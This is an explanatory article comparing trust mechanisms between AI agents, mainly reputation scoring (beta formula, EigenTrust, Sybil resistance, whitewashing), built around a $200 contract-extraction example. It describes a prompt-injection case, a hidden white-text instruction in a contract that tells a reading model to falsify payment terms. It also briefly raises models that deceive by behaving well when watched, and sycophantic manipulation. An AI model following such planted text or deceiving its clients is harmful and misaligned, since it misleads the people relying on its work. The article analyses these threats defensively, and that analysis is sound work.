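# Trust mechanisms between autonomous AI agents: reputation, stake, proof and attention-based trust compared

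## What does it mean for one AI agent to trust another, and how can that go wrong?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person or a company with little supervision. It reads documents, calls other software, sends messages and sometimes spends money. Most agents today run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to text. An agent can hand a job to another agent that does it better or more cheaply. A company that owns both agents can inspect them, but when the owners are strangers, the agent handing over the work has to decide whether to rely on a program whose workings it cannot see.

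Computer scientists have planned for such encounters for about thirty years. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, trace the idea through the agent platforms of the 1990s and the machine-readable web of the 2000s, and argue that it stalled mainly because individual agents lacked general reasoning ability. Language models removed much of that obstacle, and standards followed. In April 2025 Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents from different makers find one another and exchange tasks. A year later the Linux Foundation reported, in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), that more than 150 organisations supported A2A and over 60 supported a companion protocol for payments between agents. But Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, finds that only 5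 of 22 AI firms use A2A, so open dealing between strangers' agents is probably rarer than the list of supporters suggests.

Four kinds of evidence can help an agent decide whether to rely on another agent it doesn't know: the other agent's record, money the other agent stands to lose, proof that others can check, and what happens inside the deciding agent's own model as it reads a message.

### Trust as a decision

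One AI agent trusts another when it decides to rely on that agent for a particular task and stands to lose something if that agent fails. The agent making the decision is called the relying agent, and the agent it is evaluating is called the candidate agent.

Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* separates "reliability trust", the probability that another party will do what one depends on it to do, from "decision trust", the willingness to depend on it in a given situation. His example is an old, worn rope at a third-floor window. A person who thinks the rope might snap refuses to climb down it in a fire drill, but uses it in a real fire when there is no other way out, even though their estimate of the rope's reliability hasn't changed. Pinyol and Sabater-Mir (2011), in *Computational trust and reputation models for open multi-agent systems*, also base their definition of trust on the decision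 to rely, an idea they take from the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi.

Trust also depends on the task. *Contextual Trust* (2023) describes "e-trust", a concept that the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo and the logician Giuseppe Primiero developed for dealings between artificial agents. It allows one agent to trust another with one task and distrust it with the next. A thousand good translations, for example, are little evidence that an agent can do bookkeeping. This also limits when trust can pass along a chain. Jøsang points out that if Alice trusts Bob with her child and Bob trusts Eric with his car, it does not follow that Alice trusts Eric with either.

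Trust also exposes the relying agent to loss. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) treats reliance between autonomous agents as a gamble, since the relying agent must wait for the outcome and cannot demand it. It could check everything the other agent delivers, but checking takes time and money, and an agent that checks less to save them accepts some risk. Hu and Rong (2025) argue in *Inter-Agent Trust Models* that this vulnerability separates trust from reliance on predictable machinery, because trusting an agent also involves an assumption about its motives. It is debatable whether a language model has motives, but its owner does.

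The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993, as Jøsang reports, that models of economic dealings should drop the concept of trust because reliability, utility and risk already cover it. Jøsang replies that economic models of risk do not explain how to build systems that collect evidence about strangers, process it securely and pass it on. Both points seem right. Deciding whether to hire an agent takes only a probability, a gain and a loss, but the calculation includes no method for estimating the probability.

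### A $200 job

Suppose that a buyer agent works for a company with a batch of supplier contracts and needs the payment terms from all of them in one table. A seller agent, whose owner the buyer has never dealt with, offers to make the table for $200. A correct table is worth $400 to the buyer, so good work leaves it $200 ahead. A table with wrong dates costs it $1,000 in all: the $200 fee, plus $800 in late-payment charges and repairs. Let p be the chance that the seller does good work. On average, hiring pays if

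p × 200 > (1 − p) × 1,000.

Adding 1,000p to both sides gives 1,200p > 1,000, so the buyer should hire only if p is above 5/6, or about 0.83. The buyer gains an average of $80 per job at p = 0.9 and loses an average of $40 at p = 0.8.

With a gain G and a loss L, the threshold is L / (G + L). If a bad table cost only the wasted fee, the buyer would break even with a seller that got half its jobs right. If the bad table cost $5,000, p would have to exceed 0.96. Lowering the fee to $100 raises the gain to $300 and cuts the loss to $900, but lowers the threshold only to 0.75. Even a seller working for free would have to get more than two jobs in three right.

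The rule compares hiring with doing nothing. If the buyer could make the table itself and gain $50, hiring would have to gain more than $50 on average, and the threshold would rise to 0.875. The rule also treats a $1,000 loss as five times as bad as a $200 gain is good, which fits a buyer that places many of these jobs and can absorb the failures. Rino Falcone and Castelfranchi, whom Jøsang quotes, describe a different situation, in which the possible damage is so great that an agent refuses the risk no matter how unlikely the failure or how large the payoff.

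The buyer never observes p and can only estimate it, and some estimates rest on more evidence than others. One good result in two and 100 in 200 give the same ratio, as Wang, Hang and Singh (2014) observe in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, but the second deserves much more confidence. A seller with 6 good jobs out of 7 and another with 600 out of 700 both have a ratio of 0.857, just above the buyer's threshold. One more failure lowers the first seller's ratio to 0.75 and the second's to only 0.856.

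### Identity and agent cards

Pinyol and Sabater-Mir note that cryptography can secure agents' identities and the integrity of their messages, but gives no information about the quality of what the messages contain. The buyer can be certain that a table came from this seller, unaltered, and still have no idea whether p is 0.6 or 0.95. Identity still matters because a record, a deposit or a complaint has to attach to somebody. Agent Name Service, a project that the Linux Foundation has taken in, aims to give agents identities that others can verify.

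Under A2A, an agent describes itself in an agent card, a structured file it publishes for other agents to read. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the card as a "self-describing manifest" and lists its contents, including a name, a plain-language description, a version, the agent's skills, the ways of communicating with it and its security requirements. Another agent can read the card, settle the format of the exchange and delegate a task without human involvement, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). The seller's card might list a skill called "contract data extraction", with a sentence on its accuracy.

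The seller's owner wrote that sentence. A sample card for developers from the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts A2A, lists one skill, described only as "Say hi.", but a developer could just as easily have claimed more. The buyer also cannot inspect how the seller works, because under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents work together based on declared capabilities and don't have to share their plans or tools. Version 1.0 of the protocol introduced signed cards, which let a reader verify whose card it is, but not whether its claims are true.

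Hu and Rong make the same point about cards that reach the reader over a secure channel. They add that an owner may exaggerate on purpose, and that a language model may describe abilities it lacks without anyone intending to deceive. They would use cards to draw up a shortlist, then look for stronger evidence, such as credentials signed by a third party, before any important decision.

### Kinds of bad agent

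Candidates fail for different reasons. The simplest case is a low-quality agent that tries to do the job but often gets it wrong. If the seller botches three jobs in ten, p is 0.7 and each hire costs the buyer $160 on average, even though the seller is honest. Wang and colleagues build their model for roughly this sort of agent. They assume that each agent has a fixed type, behaves the same way towards every client and does not respond to rewards or penalties. The relying agent therefore only has to tell good agents from bad ones, not give them a reason to behave.

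A dishonest agent that wants future business responds to rewards and penalties. It could do the job properly but cuts corners when it expects to get away with it. It might run a cheap model while charging for an expensive one, or read half of the contracts and guess the rest. If anything deters it, it is the prospect of losing clients who find out. The dishonesty usually comes from the owner, who set the agent up to behave this way. Hu and Rong also take seriously the possibility that an advanced model learns to deceive without its owner's help, behaving well under observation and betraying its clients later.

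The prospect of losing clients does not deter a seller who plans to cheat once and leave. This seller takes the $200, returns a table of invented dates and never uses that identity again. Its owner may well return under a new identity to escape the bad record, which is called whitewashing and is easy wherever new identities are easy to create. Buyers cannot tell the returning cheat from an honest newcomer.

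When identities are easy to create, one party can also pose as many, which is called a Sybil attack. The seller's owner could create fifty buyer agents, have each pretend to hire the seller, and collect fifty favorable reports on work that nobody did. The same owner could run twenty sellers, so that a buyer comparing offers keeps seeing the same agent under different names, or send a buyer twenty messages that appear to confirm one another. In one classification that Pinyol and Sabater-Mir set out, 11 of 25 trust models do not account for cheating by agents that report on others.

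A compromised agent is one whose behaviour an outsider has taken over, and it can still have an honest owner, a capable model and a spotless record. The outsider can do this, for example, by prompt injection, which means placing text in a language model's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. The attack works because the model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is to work on as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them. One contract in the buyer's batch could contain an instruction in white type for any model that reads it to report payment terms of ten days for every supplier. If the seller follows that instruction, it returns a false table. The buyer faces the same danger because it reads whatever the seller sends back.

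Some agents accept a loss in order to do harm. A competitor of the buyer's company might run a seller agent and sacrifice its fee, identity and reputation so that the company misses its payments and gets into a dispute with its suppliers. The competitor's gain comes from outside the deal. If the dispute is worth $3,000 to the competitor, it still comes out ahead after losing a few hundred dollars on the job.

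These types combine. One owner can hold a hundred identities and cheat once with each, and a saboteur may prefer to compromise someone else's seller so that its owner gets the blame.

### Agents that change overnight

Older work on trust already allowed for agents whose behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues designed their method to track such agents, and they describe how hard it is to choose how fast to discount past behaviour. Discounting it quickly keeps the relying agent up to date but leaves it with little evidence, while keeping everything gives it plenty of evidence, some of which is out of date because the other agent has since changed considerably.

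An agent built on a language model can change more abruptly, with no outward sign. Its owner can replace the underlying model with a newer or cheaper one in an evening. Adding a few lines to the system prompt, the standing instructions the owner gives the model, can alter how the agent handles every job. The agent's name, identity and record stay the same. The agent card has a version field, but the owner fills that in too.

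Suppose the seller has done 95 of its last 100 jobs well. If the buyer takes p to be 0.95, it expects to gain $140. But if the owner has since moved to a cheaper model that gets only 60% of jobs right, the buyer should expect to lose $280, and the first clients after the switch will discover the change by losing money.

A hostile input works faster, and can make the agent misbehave for a single job and leave it normal for the next. Hu and Rong also describe a slower route, through sycophancy. Models that learned from human approval tend to adapt their answers to what the other party seems to want to hear, and a patient counterpart might use a long conversation to talk such an agent out of its original aim. They argue that a good reputation does not protect against manipulation at the moment of use, and that a relying agent must be able to withdraw its trust quickly. Their argument rests on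 known weaknesses of individual models. How often working agents change in these ways between paid jobs is an empirical question that matters for any method that infers p from past behaviour.

### Four kinds of evidence

Reputation is one of six trust models that Hu and Rong distinguish in agent protocols. Earlier clients report how their jobs with a candidate went, and a formula turns the reports into a reputation score. The buyer has this evidence before the job, and its own report afterwards becomes evidence for the next buyer.

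Stake is money that the seller deposits before starting work and can lose. The buyer can see the deposit. If whoever has the authority to judge finds after the job that the seller broke the rules, the seller forfeits some or all of the deposit. This penalty is called slashing.

Proof concerns a particular job, and the buyer can check it without knowing the seller's history. A zero-knowledge proof is a short proof that a statement is true, such as that a computation ran correctly, and it reveals nothing else. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, it issues a signed statement identifying the program running inside. The buyer can receive an attestation before or during the work. A proof of the computation arrives with the result, so the buyer can check the proof before using the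 result.

Attention-based trust uses evidence from inside the buyer's own model as it processes the seller's message. Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute attention weights, numbers that set how much one token draws on another. The hope is that trustworthy and untrustworthy messages produce different patterns in those weights. This evidence is available during the exchange, and the seller has to supply only the message.

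## How is a reputation score computed, and when can it be faked?

For the $200 job, the buyer needs to estimate p, the chance that the seller does good work, because hiring pays only if p is above 5/6. If the buyer has never dealt with the seller, it can estimate p from reports by the seller's earlier clients.

### Counting good and bad reports

The obvious estimate is the share of jobs that went well, but it puts a seller with a single good job at 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a more cautious formula. After s good and f bad reports, the estimate is

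(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

The formula is a standard result in statistics. Before any reports arrive, the buyer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Good reports shift weight towards high values and bad reports towards low ones, making the weight on each value proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. This curve is a beta distribution, and its average is the estimate above. The result is the same as adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job to the record and taking the share of good jobs. Seven good jobs and one bad one therefore give 0.8, a little below the raw share of 0.875, and no reports at all give 0.5.

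At an estimate of 0.5, the buyer would lose an average of $400 per hire, so it turns an unknown seller away. One good report raises the estimate to 2/3, and three more raise it to 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6, where the buyer breaks even. A fifth raises it to 6/7, or 0.857, and the buyer expects to gain about $29.

Five good reports are therefore enough to get a stranger hired. The formula doesn't account for who wrote them, so the seller's owner can submit all five through invented buyers. *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems* (Aldini, 2016) lists this attack as ballot stuffing, along with its opposite, bad-mouthing. For example, an honest seller with 50 good jobs and 2 bad ones has an estimate of 0.94. Ten invented complaints from a competitor lower it to 0.80, and the buyer chooses another seller.

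Even five genuine reports are weak evidence. On the beta calculation, there is a one-in-three chance that the seller's true p is below 5/6. Wang and colleagues therefore track certainty as well as probability. They measure certainty by how far the curve has moved from the flat line that represents knowing nothing. One bad report gives a certainty of 0.25, and a hundred that agree give 0.99. A buyer that requires high certainty won't hire a seller with only five reports. This mainly protects the buyer from bad luck, because an owner who can invent five reports can usually invent a hundred.

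Jøsang and Ismail also let a report's weight depend on the value of the job. If a $200 job counts as 1 and a $2 job as 0.01, five good reports on $2 jobs move the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.51. This stops a seller from building a reputation on small jobs. It does less against an owner who controls both the buyers and the seller, because the buyers can pay the seller $200 each time and the owner gets the money back, minus any fees.

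### Old reports and doubtful reporters

A seller can get worse, so old reports should count for less. Jøsang and Ismail use a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. When a new report arrives, the buyer multiplies its counts of good and bad jobs by λ and then adds the report. All reports count equally when λ is 1, and only the latest counts when λ is 0.

Suppose a seller has done 100 good jobs when its owner switches to a model that fails every time. With λ = 1, the estimate starts at 0.99 and stays above the break-even point of 5/6 until the twentieth failure in a row. With λ = 0.9, it starts at 0.92, falls to the break-even point after the first failure, and drops to 0.76 after the second.

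Faster forgetting lowers the highest estimate a seller can reach. With λ = 0.9, the count of good jobs can never exceed 10, however many the seller completes, so the estimate can never exceed 11/12. At λ = 0.75 the ceiling is 5/6, and a buyer that forgets this fast will never hire anyone for the contract job. Wang and colleagues avoid choosing λ by hand by having the relying agent check how well the seller's past record predicted its latest behaviour, then weight the past accordingly.

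Reporters can be unreliable too. Jøsang and Ismail's answer is to shrink a report according to the reporter's own reputation. If the reporter's record contains g good and b bad entries, its s good reports about the seller count as only

2gs / ((b + 2)(s + f + 2) + 2g)

and its bad reports shrink in the same proportion. One good report from a reporter with three good entries and no bad ones counts as half a report. Three bad entries on the reporter's record would cut that to 0.29, while a thousand good ones and no bad ones would raise it almost to 1. A report from an unknown reporter counts as zero. The five invented buyers now achieve nothing, and the seller stays at 0.5.

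The owner can then give the invented buyers good records by having them praise one another. Jøsang and Ismail describe a case on eBay in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly by rating each other and partly through honest sales, and the buyer became suspicious only just before paying. The beta system does not solve this problem, because its design assumes that somebody has authenticated every agent and that no agent can change its identity.

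A reporter's reputation as a trading partner may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a seller that does excellent work may still lie about its competitors. In TRAVOS, a trust model that Luke Teacy and co-authors published in 2006, the relying agent instead judges reporters by their past reports. It compares what a reporter told it about other agents with how those agents then performed. If the reporter has often been wrong, the relying agent moves the reporter's new reports towards the estimate it would have made with no information. The relying agent also computes confidence intervals for a partner's reliability, as Hu and Rong note, and consults reporters when its own experience leaves too much doubt.

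Wang and colleagues add that a confident mistake should count against a reporter more than a tentative one. Suppose two reporters call a seller bad, one on the basis of a single job and the other claiming a hundred, and the seller turns out to be excellent. If both reports count as completely wrong, the tentative reporter gets 0.25 of a bad mark and the confident one gets 0.99.

These methods work only if the buyer has since dealt with the sellers it received reports on, so a new buyer has nothing to check the reports against. A liar can also evade them by reporting truthfully on every seller except the one it wants to promote.

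### Paying for honest reports

A marketplace could pay clients to report honestly, but it can't directly observe whether a job went well. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) describes peer prediction, which rewards a client when its report helps predict another client's report.

In his example, a seller is equally likely to be good or poor. Clients of a good seller have a good experience 85% of the time, and clients of a poor one 45% of the time. A client that had a bad experience should expect another client to report a good one with a probability of 0.54. The marketplace predicts the same probability if the client reports honestly, but 0.71 if it falsely reports a good experience. Each client's score is the logarithm of the probability that the marketplace gave to the other client's actual report, so better predictions score higher. An honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one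 −0.76, so the client earns more by being honest as long as the other client is honest too. The marketplace can add a constant to the scores to make the payments positive.

Loiseau notes that the method has two other equilibria, one where everybody always reports "good" and one where everybody always reports "bad", but he considers them less likely. That seems reasonable for strangers who cannot coordinate, but not when one owner controls the reporters. If they all report "good" whatever happened, each scores −0.34, which is higher than honest reporting scores after any experience, so the marketplace would reward the owner for false reports.

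### EigenTrust and trusted starting points

The beta formula adds up reports about one seller. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) describes a method for computing scores for a whole network at once. The method was designed for file-sharing networks, where some participants uploaded corrupt or fake files. Its central idea is that an endorsement should count for more if it comes from an agent that others endorse.

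Each agent i first scores every other agent j by subtracting the number of bad dealings it has had with j from the number of good ones. It then sets negative scores to zero and divides each score by the sum of the resulting scores. The result, c(i, j), is the share of i's endorsement that goes to j. The shares add up to 1, so to give one agent a larger share, i has to give others less. Without this division, a dishonest agent could give its friends arbitrarily high scores.

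Together, these shares form a table, C. Agent i can ask the agents it endorses for their opinions and weight each opinion by how much it endorses the agent giving it. It can then ask the agents that those agents endorse, and so on. After enough rounds, under fairly mild conditions, every agent arrives at the same list of scores, t. Kamvar and colleagues picture someone walking through the network at random, moving from each agent to one that it endorses. An agent's score is the share of time the walker spends at that agent.

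A group of agents that endorse only one another would trap this walker. Kamvar and colleagues therefore choose a few pre-trusted agents, for example the network's founders, and send the walker back to one of them at random with probability a at every step. The list p gives each pre-trusted agent an equal share and everyone else zero. An agent that endorses nobody also has its endorsement passed to the pre-trusted agents. Each round of the calculation then replaces t with

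(1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

where Cᵀt means that each agent collects the scores of those endorsing it, in proportion to their endorsements. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing, which took fewer than ten in a simulated network of 1,000 agents.

Consider four agents with a = 0.1. A is pre-trusted, A and B endorse only each other, and X and Y endorse only each other. The calculation starts with all trust at A. After one round, A has 0.10 and B has 0.90. After two rounds, A has 0.91 and B has 0.09. The swings get smaller until A settles at 0.526 and B at 0.474. X and Y get nothing, because no chain of endorsements leads from A to them. If a were zero and all four agents started with equal scores, X and Y would keep half of the trust indefinitely.

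Now suppose that X does one honest job for A, and A gives X 10% of its endorsement. X and Y together end up with 33% of all trust. The walker moves from A to X on only about 3% of its steps, but it then moves back and forth between X and Y for ten steps on average before the return to A.

| | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair endorses only itself | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0% | 0% |
| A gives X 10% of its endorsement | 36.9% | 29.9% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
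| The same, but Y does not exist | 52.6% | 42.6% | 4.7% | – |

In the last row, X endorses nobody, so creating Y multiplies X's own score by almost four. With Y, X needs only 16% of A's endorsement to rank above B, instead of more than half.

A buyer cannot put these scores straight into its hiring rule. They add up to 1 across the network, so a score of 0.175 does not mean that X does 17.5% of its jobs well. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are relative, and that two agents with equal scores could both be excellent or both mediocre. Subtracting bad jobs from good ones also rewards volume. A seller with 600 good jobs and 100 bad ones for a client has a total of 500, five times that of a seller with 100 good jobs and no failures. The buyer would probably do better to use EigenTrust to decide whose reports to count, and then the beta formula to estimate p from them.

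### EigenTrust under attack

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in simulations of around a hundred agents. In their standard setting, honest agents also sent a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. When 40% of the agents were malicious and endorsed one another, about 87% of downloads were bad if agents picked a source at random. With EigenTrust, about 10% were bad, and much of that came from honest agents' mistakes. The pre-trusted agents were important because without them, the malicious agents greatly raised their scores by endorsing one another.

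Attackers did more damage by behaving well some of the time. In a network of 20 malicious and 53 honest agents, the attackers did the most damage when half the files they sent were good. At that rate, 28% of downloads were bad.

Attackers were even more efficient when they divided the work. Some sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners that sent only bad ones. Together they provided about 400 good files for every 5,000 bad downloads, compared with over 1,000 when each attacker mixed good and bad files. This strategy exploits EigenTrust's assumption that an agent that provides good files also gives honest opinions.

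Kamvar and colleagues also discuss two attacks that they didn't simulate. New agents start with a score of zero, so the designers send 10% of downloads to agents with no score to give them a chance. In the first attack, someone with thousands of identities fills that pool and discards each identity after sending one bad file from it, so honest newcomers are hardly ever picked. In the second, an agent sends a virus once in every hundred files and otherwise behaves perfectly. Kamvar and colleagues accept that EigenTrust does not address this.

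The simulations show that mutual praise alone can fail to fake a good reputation, but they make the defence look stronger than it would be for hired agents. A simulated downloader recognises a bad file straight away and tries another source, whereas someone who buys a table of payment terms might not discover a wrong date until a late-payment charge arrives.

Kamvar and colleagues assign several other agents to compute each agent's score, so no agent computes its own. Disagreements are settled by majority vote, and agents can't choose whose score they compute. Kamvar and colleagues estimate that a group controlling more than 40% of the network could still influence the results. They think a group that large is unlikely unless one party creates thousands of identities, so the defense again depends on how hard it is to create an identity.

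### Why separate identities are hard to prove

Every score that depends on the number of reporters assumes that different names belong to different parties. Douceur concludes in *The Sybil Attack* that agents in a large open network practically cannot establish this among themselves.

His argument starts from a network in which no authority guarantees one name per party and agents know one another only through messages. An agent can then test whether two names belong to two parties only by setting a task that one party could not manage alone. It might, for example, require every name to solve a different computational puzzle within the same minute. Douceur proves four limits on such tests:

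- A party with fifty times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pass as fifty participants.
- If the tests do not all happen at the same time, one party can pass them one after another under as many names as it likes.
- If existing members can vouch for new ones, and five vouchers are enough, an attacker who gets five false names accepted can admit any number of others.
- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can present several names, up to the number of honest members divided by the number of vouchers required. With 1,000 honest members and five vouchers, that is 200 names.

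AI agents differ enormously in computing power. An honest seller may run on one small rented server, while anyone with a credit card can rent a thousand for an hour. The puzzle would have to be easy enough for the seller to solve, so it would hardly slow an attacker down.

Douceur's argument does not apply where an authority vouches for identities. A marketplace could require a company registration or a bank account for every agent's owner. Douceur points out that many systems that seem to have no authority rely on one anyway, such as those that identify computers by internet addresses, which a central body allocates. His conclusion also does not rule out charging for identities, which an attacker could still buy but may not find worth the price.

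Kamvar and colleagues suggested a different barrier, requiring each new member to read distorted text from an image, which programs could not do reliably at the time. This defence does not work in a market where every legitimate participant is a program.

### Scores that false identities cannot raise

A network that cannot keep out false identities could try to use a reputation score that false identities don't improve. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman worked out in 2005 when such a score is possible. Loiseau presents the main results in lectures based on *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, a chapter by Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011).

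How well a score resists false identities depends on whether it is symmetric. Traupman defines a score as symmetric if relabeling the agents doesn't change it. Such a score depends only on the pattern of endorsements and gives no agent a special role. Loiseau states in lectures that no symmetric score can prevent an agent from improving its rank with false identities, except a trivial one, such as a score that ranks all agents equally.

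In the four-agent network, A and B endorse each other, and so do X and Y. Without the information that A is pre-trusted, the two pairs are identical, so any symmetric score must treat them the same way. The same weakness exists in any network. An attacker that ranks below some agent W can build a complete copy of the network out of its own identities. One of those identities then has the same position in the copy as W has in the original, so a symmetric score must give it the same value as W.

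Software can easily copy a large network. Loiseau also reports a stronger theorem that no symmetric score is safe, even if the attacker can add only one identity. In his lectures, he lists PageRank, Google's ranking method, among the scores that fail.

EigenTrust with a chosen pre-trusted agent is not symmetric, so it can give X and Y scores of zero. But asymmetry alone doesn't prevent faking, because in the table above X still raised its score by inventing Y once A had endorsed X.

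A score based on maximum flow is harder to fake. The buyer starts from itself and treats each endorsement as a pipe of limited width. If the buyer trusts A with 10 units, A trusts X with 1, and X and Y trust each other with 1,000, only 1 unit can flow from the buyer to X. X's owner can't raise X's score by adding false identities behind X, because they don't widen the pipe from A.

An agent can still improve its rank by lowering other agents' scores that depend on its endorsements. Suppose the buyer trusts V with 5 units and W with 3, while V trusts W with 4. W can receive 7 units in total, so it ranks above V, which can receive 5. If V withdraws its endorsement, W drops to 3 and V ranks first.

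PathRank, another score in Loiseau's lectures, also closes this gap. It scores each agent by the best chain of endorsements from the starting agent to it. Extending a chain never makes it stronger, so an agent that ranks above V cannot owe its position to a chain through V, and V gains nothing by withdrawing its endorsement. Under PathRank, an agent cannot improve its rank by adding identities or by misreporting its opinion of others.

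This protection has drawbacks. PathRank ignores most of the evidence, since a hundred separate chains leading to a seller count for no more than the best one. It also computes a separate ranking for each starting agent, so a new buyer that has had no dealings with anyone has no ranking of its own. If the buyer relies on somebody else's choice of starting agent, whoever controls that agent can influence every score.

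*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presents SumUp, an online voting system that uses a trust network much as maximum flow does. SumUp is designed to limit an attacker's false votes to the number of links between the attacker's identities and honest users. An attacker with ten thousand identities and three such links would get about three votes.

*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) examines the trade-offs in designing a reputation system that works for many purposes, needs no trusted party and resists Sybil attacks. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system and proves it correct under very pessimistic assumptions. Christiano observes that many existing systems rely on keeping their formula secret or on avoiding high-stakes uses. A public registry of agents that publishes its scoring rule cannot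 rely on secrecy, though the stakes in the $200 job would be modest.

### The price of a new name

A Sybil attack uses many names at once, but a cheat can also whitewash, which means dropping a name with a bad reputation and starting again under a new one. An open textbook from eCampusOntario calls whitewashing a cost of cheap pseudonyms, a phrase it takes from work by Friedman and Paul Resnick. In 2001 they asked what happens in a market where anyone can do this for free.

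Their argument is that buyers can't tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, so they treat both the same. If newcomers do as well as established sellers, a cheat can return as a newcomer the next day and be no worse off. To deter cheating, newcomers therefore have to do worse than sellers with a good record, by at least as much as a seller can gain from cheating once. This applies to honest newcomers too, although they have done nothing wrong.

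Suppose a seller charges $200 for a table. An honest table costs it $100 in computing and checking, and an invented one costs almost nothing, so the seller earns $100 from honest work and about $200 from cheating. Suppose also that it values $1 from its next job at 90 cents today, partly because there may not be a next job. If a new name gives immediate access to full-price jobs, an entry fee of about $111 is enough to remove the gain from cheating, because the cheat has to pay it before its next job, and $111 then is equivalent to about $100 today. An honest seller that expects many jobs can afford the fee, but one that wants to do a single job would pay more for its name than the job earns. A refundable deposit would be less of a burden.

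Without a fee, newcomers lose business instead. Under the beta formula, a new seller starts with a score of 0.5, which is too low to get the contract job even if it works for free. It has to start with buyers that lose only what they paid if the job fails. After five good reports from them, it can compete for the $200 job.

EigenTrust is harsher, since a newcomer and a known cheat can both have a score of zero. This removes any reason to change names, but it puts every new seller at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick preferred a free name that its holder can never replace. An agent's owner would get one such name for a whole market, so a bad record would stay with the owner. This again requires an authority that can recognise an owner who applies twice. Hu and Rong cite Friedman and Resnick for the broader point that even an ideal reputation system needs plenty of honest feedback and identities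 that are hard to fake.

### Keeping a good name and cashing it in

Even an accurate record of the seller's past behaviour can mislead the buyer if the seller has a reason to act differently.

A good name is worth keeping if the future profit it brings is larger than the gain from cheating now. Let v be the seller's profit on each honest job, g the extra gain from cheating once, and δ the value today of $1 from the next job. If a cheat never gets hired again, honesty pays when

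δv / (1 − δ) ≥ g.

The left side is the value of all future honest jobs, δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on. For the contract job, v and g are both $100, so the condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. With δ = 0.9, a seller that cheats would give up $900 in future profit to gain $100, so it has good reason to do the work properly. Jøsang and Ismail call this effect "the shadow of the future", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

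The reputation system matters because it tells every buyer when the seller cheats one of them. Suppose the seller serves 100 buyers in random order and they do not share reports. If it cheats one buyer, it loses only that buyer's future business, or one job in a hundred, so honesty pays only if δ is at least 0.99. When buyers share reports, the threshold falls to 0.5. Loiseau draws the same contrast for players who meet in random pairs.

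The condition fails when one job is much larger than the jobs that will follow it. Suppose the seller usually does $200 jobs and has δ = 0.9, and a buyer offers it $5,000 for a large set of contracts that would cost $2,500 to process honestly. If the seller invents the answers, it gains an extra $2,500 and loses future business worth $900, so it would need a δ above 0.96 to stay honest. If it expected jobs of that size regularly, its future profits would grow too, and a δ of 0.5 would again be enough.

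A seller can also plan for this. Twenty honest jobs at $200 give it an estimate of 0.95, and it earns $2,000 along the way. Discounting doubtful reporters doesn't help, because none of the reports is false. Forgetting old reports doesn't help either, because the recent ones are just as good. The men who tried to sell the painting on eBay had partly followed this plan.

The beta formula estimates how often the seller does good work across all its jobs. That average is suitable for a low-quality agent, which fails more or less at random, but not for an agent that chooses when to fail. A seller that cheats on one job in a hundred has an estimate of about 0.98, but if it always cheats on the most valuable job, p is zero for the buyer with that job.

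The buyer can restore the condition by dividing the $5,000 job into 25 batches of $200 and checking each one before ordering the next. The seller can then gain only $100 at a time by cheating, and the $900 of business with other clients gives it a reason to finish even the last batch honestly. This only works if the buyer can spot a bad batch quickly.

### When a reputation score holds up

Forging a record is profitable only if it costs less than the owner gains from it. Suppose a marketplace charges $20 for each identity, adds a 5% commission to every payment, and accepts reports only from buyers that have paid. To raise a seller's score from 0.5 to 6/7, the owner needs one seller and five buyers, which cost $120, and five fake $200 payments, which cost $50 in commission. The owner spends $170, then takes $200 from a real buyer for an invented table, making a $30 profit.

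A commission of 10% would turn this into a loss of $20, but only the first time. The owner can reuse its five buyers to promote the next seller for $120. The commission keeps working only if buyers stop believing reporters who praised sellers that turned out badly, as TRAVOS and Wang and colleagues propose. Tying reports to real payments therefore helps only when each payment costs the owner something it doesn't get back.

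How quickly bad work is reported matters just as much. One bad report lowers the seller's estimate from 6/7 to 3/4 and ends its chances with this buyer. But if a wrong date takes a month to cause a missed payment, a software seller that serves fifty clients at once can sell fifty invented tables for $10,000 before anyone reports it. To deter cheating, the future business a seller stands to lose has to outweigh everything it can gain before the first report appears, which may be far more than the gain from one job.

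Identities must also be expensive or lasting enough that a cheat cannot simply return under a new one. The pattern of endorsements alone cannot show which group of agents is genuine, so the buyer needs a starting point that it has reason to trust. The safest is its own past dealings. An agent placing its first order has none, so it has to borrow another party's list of trusted agents.

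## Do reputation scores for AI agents work in practice?

ERC-8004, a draft standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains, has put reputation among AI agents to a public test. Blockchains are ledgers that many computers keep jointly and anyone can read. A buyer new to a seller can look up the seller's identity and other clients' ratings in the registries without joining a marketplace. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed the standard in *ERC-8004* as an addition to A2A, which they believed assumed that the two agents already trusted each other. OB-David's research forum post, *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, dates the launch on Ethereum to 29 January 2026.

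### The three registries

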